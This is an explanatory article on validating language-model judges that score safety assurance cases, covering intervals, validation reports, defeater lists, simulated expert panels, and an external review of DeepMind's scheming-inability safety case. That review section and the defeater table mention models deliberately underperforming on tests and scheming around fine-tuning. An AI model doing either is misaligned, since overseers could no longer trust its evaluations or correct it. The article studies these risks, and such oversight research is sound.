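3. For a 90% interval, multiply the number of cases in the second set plus one by 0.9, and round up. With 30 cases, this gives 28.
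4. Take the 28th error on the list. If it is 1.2 points, the interval for a new case is its corrected score plus or minus 1.2.

A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases in the second set, and with exactly 19 its width depends entirely on the largest error.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. The interval might contain the experts' score for nearly every good case but miss it for many poor ones. This is a realistic worry, because Jin's results show much larger errors on unsafe conversations. It's therefore worth counting the misses among poor cases separately.

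### A one-page validation report

Anyone who receives a score needs to know what the scoring method has been tested on. The report below is invented and covers one criterion, argument criticism and defeat, for which 1 is the best score.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Material | Finished safety cases for medical pumps, written by people, with 50 to 400 elements |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt and settings; average of eight runs |
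| Experts | Three from outside the project, who rated the cases separately; ICC 0.60 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.73) |
| Cases | 60, of which 30 served to fit the correction and 30 to test it |
| Uncorrected result on the test cases | Correlation 0.75; offset +0.1; average error 0.7 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Judge 0.43, experts 1.1 |
| Correction | expert = 1.9 × judge − 2.89 |
| Corrected result on the test cases | Average error 0.6 |
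| Comparison with a single expert | Error larger by 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29); margin of 0.3 fixed in advance; passed |
| Planted flaws | Named 23 of 24 (80% to 99%); false alarms on 2 of 24 sound copies (2% to 26%) |
| Interval for one case | Corrected score ± 1.2, meant to cover 90% of cases |
| Not tested | Drafts, AI-written cases, other kinds of device |

The correction helps much less here than in the six-case example, because the correlation is 0.75 instead of 0.99. This result is more typical, and the report should include it even if the improvement is disappointing.

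Researchers should state which statistic each threshold applies to. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on disasters, required agreement of at least 0.7 between judges and people but didn't specify how to measure it. All four judges reached 0.7 on the share of matching labels, but only one did on kappa.

The validation expires when something it depends on changes. These are good reasons to recalibrate:

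- **The judge changes.** This includes a new model version, as with the shifts in severity that Sunkavalli measured, and any change to the prompt, the settings, the scale or the number of runs.
- **The material changes.** Examples are a new kind of system, much longer cases, or cases written by AI. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace an expert on legal answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by language models.
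- **The experts or their standards change.** One of Jin's three experts gave an average resistance score of 51, while the other two gave 62 and 63, so replacing a single person can move the target by several points.
- **Developers start revising their cases with the judge's help.** The scores may then improve more than the arguments do.
- **New expert ratings fall outside the intervals too often.** Experts can rate a random sample of new cases every few months. With 90% intervals and 20 cases, about two should fall outside. Five or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

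## Deciding what a score may be used for

How accurate a judge has to be depends on what people do with its scores. These are four possible uses, from the least demanding to the most:

| Use | What the judge must do well | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafts of one case | Rank versions of the same case | The author keeps the worse draft |
| Ordering a queue for human review | Rank different cases | A dangerous case waits longer for a reviewer |
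| Flagging cases on which judges disagree | Score on the same calibrated scale as the other judges | Reviewers chase false alarms, or relax because the judges share a blind spot |
| Accepting or rejecting a case | Almost never miss a fatal flaw | An unsafe system goes into use, or a safe one stays out of use |

### What each use demands

An author comparing two drafts can mostly ignore the judge's severity, because a judge that is a point too harsh on one draft is usually a point too harsh on the other, but noise between runs does matter. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 between runs and each draft gets five runs, the two averages must differ by about one point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.3 is enough. The author should still read both drafts, since a better score may only reflect the judge's bias.

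Ordering a queue is harder because the judge has to compare different cases. If it scores long cases lower than equally good short ones, the order will be wrong even if it ranks drafts of any one case perfectly. This does little damage if reviewers eventually read every case. But if they have time for only 60 of 100 cases and approve the rest unread, they are in effect accepting 40 cases on the judge's scores alone. Reviewers can guard against this by also reading some randomly chosen cases from the back of the queue.

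Each judge's scores need to be calibrated before disagreements are used to flag cases. Otherwise, a rule that flags any difference of one point would flag many cases only because one judge is stricter, as DeepSeek-R1 was in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. The disagreements that remain after calibration concern the case itself and are a good reason for closer human review. Judges that agree may all have overlooked the same gap, so agreement isn't a good reason to skip that review.

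Accepting a case requires much more. According to the review guidance that Yu's team cite, a certification authority accepts a case if it has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. The decision depends on the worst flaw in the case, so a judge that is right on average may still be unsuitable for making it.

Showing that a judge rarely misses fatal flaws also takes a lot of testing. For us to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them, it would have to find 59 out of 59, or 299 out of 299 for a miss rate below 1%. No published test of a judge on assurance cases comes close to this.

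Rejecting a case carries less risk than accepting one, provided someone checks the reason. If a judge's output lists the overinfusion goal as unsupported, a person can confirm this in a minute and send the case back. A finding that a case has no serious flaws cannot be checked that quickly.

### The case for scoring

Supporters of automated review point out that writing and refining an assurance case by hand can take several months, and that reviewing it takes considerable expertise. Yu's team hope that language models can make this work more efficient, consistent and accurate.

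Speed is the most plausible of these benefits. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that Basia Sall of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in a talk that AI was shortening the agency's reviews. This suggests that safety regulators want the time savings too, though it isn't evidence about scoring.

A judge can also apply the same prompt to every case and repeat the review after every change, which few companies could ask their experts to do. This makes reviews repeatable in principle, but users have to measure repeatability themselves, because the four models in Yu's experiment agreed on scores about as often as chance would predict.

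Early warning is probably the strongest argument. An author can get a review on the day they finish a branch, when missing evidence is still easy to supply, instead of waiting months for the authority to notice the gap. A flaw that the judge misses at this stage does limited harm if experts review the case later. Yu's team concludes that models can't yet replace human reviewers, because they sometimes make things up and often write reviews too generic to be useful.

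### The sceptics' case

Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. The works proposed using models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate parts of an argument into a formal notation. Only eight described a test of whether the method worked.

Some of these tests were quizzes about notation, such as whether a parent element can have several children, and the answers are in manuals available online. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so the models may have memorized them. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what aviation standards require. The pair conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

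They raised this objection six months before Yu's experiment appeared, but it applies there too, since Yu's cases were also small and already published. Good results on such cases wouldn't show that a judge is fit for certification work. They also argue that language models repeat patterns from their training data without regard for the truth, which is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The objection to the tests doesn't depend on that claim, though, and answering it will take tests on full, unpublished cases.

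Supporters can reply that human review is variable too. Experts often disagree about the same case, and Bloomfield asks in his 2025 slides why he preferred the "worse" safety report. Engineers now have to justify using AI, but he expects the burden of proof to shift, so that they may have to justify not using it.

Graydon and Lehman argue that it isn't enough to assume "humans err, therefore automation is good". A person still has to supervise the model's review, which is a different task from reviewing the case, and nobody knows how well people supervise such reviews. An expert who has just seen a score of 4 out of 5 may read the case less carefully than one who hasn't seen a score.

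The reply about human variability is still partly right, because a judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But when everyone uses the same judge, its errors can repeat across cases. Ten experts reviewing ten cases will probably overlook different things, whereas a single judge that tends to overlook shared sensors may miss that flaw in all ten.

A fair test would also compare the judge with experts who have other help. The NASA pair suggest giving reviewers a checklist of common defeaters, which takes little effort and carries no risk of hallucination. A useful experiment would give the same cases, with planted flaws, to experts working alone, experts with a checklist and experts with a judge's review, and count the flaws each group finds.

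The savings from automation are also disputed. The pair argue that automating some of the typing may save little because thinking is the hard part of the work. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that NASA's longer memorandum questioned whether it is realistic to ask a model the same question five times and average the answers. For scoring, the repeated runs are probably affordable. The bigger problem is that a score saves almost no expert time if the expert still has to read the whole case.

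### How an average can hide a fatal gap

In a medical example from Clegg and colleagues, one AI agent assesses the risks for a patient who needs a general anaesthetic, and other agents assess the same patient as specialists. A judge then scores how well the assessments match, from 0 to 100 (best).

The danger they have in mind is bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. The high oxygen levels used during an anaesthetic can then cause severe and often fatal lung damage, even years after the treatment. Suppose the first agent misses the bleomycin but does everything else perfectly:

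| Part of the score | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the specialist's risks | 30% | 0.9 (nine of ten) | 27 |
| Includes the critical items | 30% | 0.4 (the most allowed after one major miss) | 12 |
| Is correct and specific | 20% | 1.0 | 20 |
| Puts the risks in the right order | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
| Recommends the right actions | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **79** |

A score of 79 falls in the "Medium" band, although the omission could kill the patient. The scoring rules therefore set a second limit, which caps the total at 69 if the assessment misses a critical item. This puts the score in the "Low" band and triggers a human review.

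A score for an assurance case could have a similar cap, so that a case with an unsupported main claim fails however well it scores on the other criteria. But a cap works only if something detects the omission. If the specialist agents miss the bleomycin too, the assessments match and the score may be close to 100. Clegg's team built the system as an illustration and did not report how often this happens.

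### A list of defeaters

A list of defeaters avoids the averaging. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which a single open defeater leaves a claim and every claim above it unsupported. An open doubt about overinfusion would therefore leave "the pump is safe" unsupported, however good the other branches are.

Each defeater needs a decision. The team may refute it, or they may find that it is right and change the system or the argument. If only a minor doubt remains, someone can assess the risk and formally accept it. Part of a list for the pump case might look like this:

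| Defeater | Status | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supports "Overinfusion is mitigated" | Open | The author adds the missing argument and evidence |
| The controller and the alarm rely on the same flow sensor | Confirmed | The engineers add a second sensor, and the author revises the argument |
| The 15-minute period in SR1.2 may be too long | Refuted | The author adds the clinical data that settled the question |
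| The test laboratory was slightly cooler than a hospital ward | Accepted as a minor doubt | The safety manager signs the risk assessment |

Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be right, would do the most damage to the argument and take the least work to settle. A language-model judge could draft the list of defeaters, and its written reviews would be more useful for this than its scores.

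The number of doubts a judge lists means little, because it can produce 20 trivial ones and miss the one that matters. Graydon and Lehman also point out that some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a power cut. A proper hazard analysis should already have found those, so it's unclear how much a separate search for defeaters adds, and that search shouldn't replace the hazard analysis.

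### A probability for each claim

Another option is to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Barrett's team tried this on a safety case template for AI systems. The template's top claim is that deploying the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The probabilities came from an adaptation of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The adaptation used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini instead of human experts, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

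The procedure has four steps:

1. Each simulated expert estimates the probability of an event, from 0% to 100%. The model runs at a high temperature.
2. The program calculates the average and the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, it stops.
3. Otherwise, the simulated experts see a summary of the answers and try again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to those who changed their answers less between rounds.

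The weighting is questionable, because a simulated expert that sticks to a wrong answer counts for more than one that corrects itself.

The team first tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all published after the model's training cutoff and resolved by the time of the test. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, even though the forecasters there sometimes had more than six months of extra information. The panel's probabilities were also less extreme. But as with the judge that scores every case 3, good calibration alone doesn't show that the panel can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

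The test also provides some evidence for flagging disagreements. When the simulated experts' answers varied more, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so flagging may work but needs a larger test.

The team then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was right. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 7 percentage points:

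| Defeater | Average probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
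| Developers can't see every improvement made to a model | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues call these estimates consistent. They are consistent enough to separate the last defeater from the other seven, but those seven are within 11 points of each other, so a single run of the panel couldn't reliably rank them.

The variation is also larger than we might expect from 50 independent opinions. If 50 independent estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, their plain average should have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points between runs. The feedback between rounds may have pulled whole panels in one direction, or the weighting may have let a few members dominate. Either way, a panel of 50 copies of one model is equivalent to far fewer than 50 independent experts.

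Nobody compared the defeater probabilities with expert judgement of safety cases, and this is the most important gap. The test on Metaculus questions, which had known answers, can't show that 69% is about right, because there is no known answer to whether "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" defeats a particular claim. The team suggest combining simulated panels with human experts.

### Why seven claims need 99.3% each

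Even accurate probabilities would be hard to use because doubts add up. Barrett's team show this with a small part of the cyberattack case, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. That claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five days and shutting the system down within one more.

The argument has seven parts. Each of the three steps needs evidence and a reason to think that the evidence is good enough, which makes six. The seventh is an assumption that each step follows the last without delay. If all seven have to be true and are independent, we multiply their probabilities. For an overall confidence of 95%, with the same probability p for each part, that gives:

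p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. The seven parts can share a total doubt of 5%, or 0.71% each, so p = 0.9929. Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every part. A claim such as "executives will shut the system down within a day" is unlikely to deserve that much confidence.

In the team's example, the evidence for the three steps has probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the other parts gives an overall confidence of 20%. Adding up the doubts instead and subtracting them from 100% gives a negative number, which the team rounds up to zero. Longer arguments need even higher confidence in each part. With 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, the overall confidence would be about 50%.

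These results partly reflect the assumptions. The method penalises thoroughness, because adding a well-supported but slightly uncertain claim always lowers the total. It also assumes that every part is necessary, when sometimes one is enough. If two independent monitoring systems each have a 90% chance of detecting an attack, the chance that at least one detects it is 99%.

Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using the overall figures mainly for comparison, such as deciding which of two arguments is stronger or where to look for more evidence. Practitioners are even more doubtful. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 viewed putting numbers on confidence in a safety case positively, and 13 viewed it negatively. A judge's claim probabilities are probably most useful for finding the weakest claims, which experts can then examine.

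### What human reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

A good review can contain much besides a verdict. For example, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reports a review Barrett also led, the six reviewers describe problems with what Google DeepMind's case covers, its reasoning and when it stops being valid.

The reviewers first asked what decision the case was meant to support, and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had only published it as research. It's unclear whether "internal deployment" in the case means deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It's also unclear whether "AI model" means the language model alone or includes its tools and memory. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, which had 11 components, and noted that DeepMind's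 tests covered only one of them.

The reviewers then looked for real events that contradict DeepMind's reasoning. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012. The software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen, which weakens DeepMind's premise that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The example is imperfect because the loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm.

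They rated the evidence in words instead of numbers. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on those tests, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks this ability in real use. A single score would have hidden this difference. Two reviewers also tried a numerical approach and found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results weren't directly useful.

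The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In the first, they challenge the tests, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on them. The second is that an AI system can work too fast and produce too much for people to realistically check. The third is that testing a product isn't enough without assurance about the organisation and processes behind it, as in aviation and nuclear power.

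Finally, the reviewers asked how long the case would remain valid. It relies on the AI system lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind will be working to improve some of them, such as planning and situational awareness, because they make a system more useful. The reviewers recommended that the case specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

A score of 2 out of 5 would give DeepMind none of these points to act on. A model's written review might include some of them, but nobody has published a comparison on this case. The human reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which counters the authors' bias but doesn't produce a neutral rating. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold some of the missing information privately.

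Not all of this needed four person-months. Many of the problems were clear when the reviewers first read the case separately, and with closer contact they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing documents. A language-model judge could help with that first check by looking for undefined terms and a missing system description or expiry condition before the experts start work.
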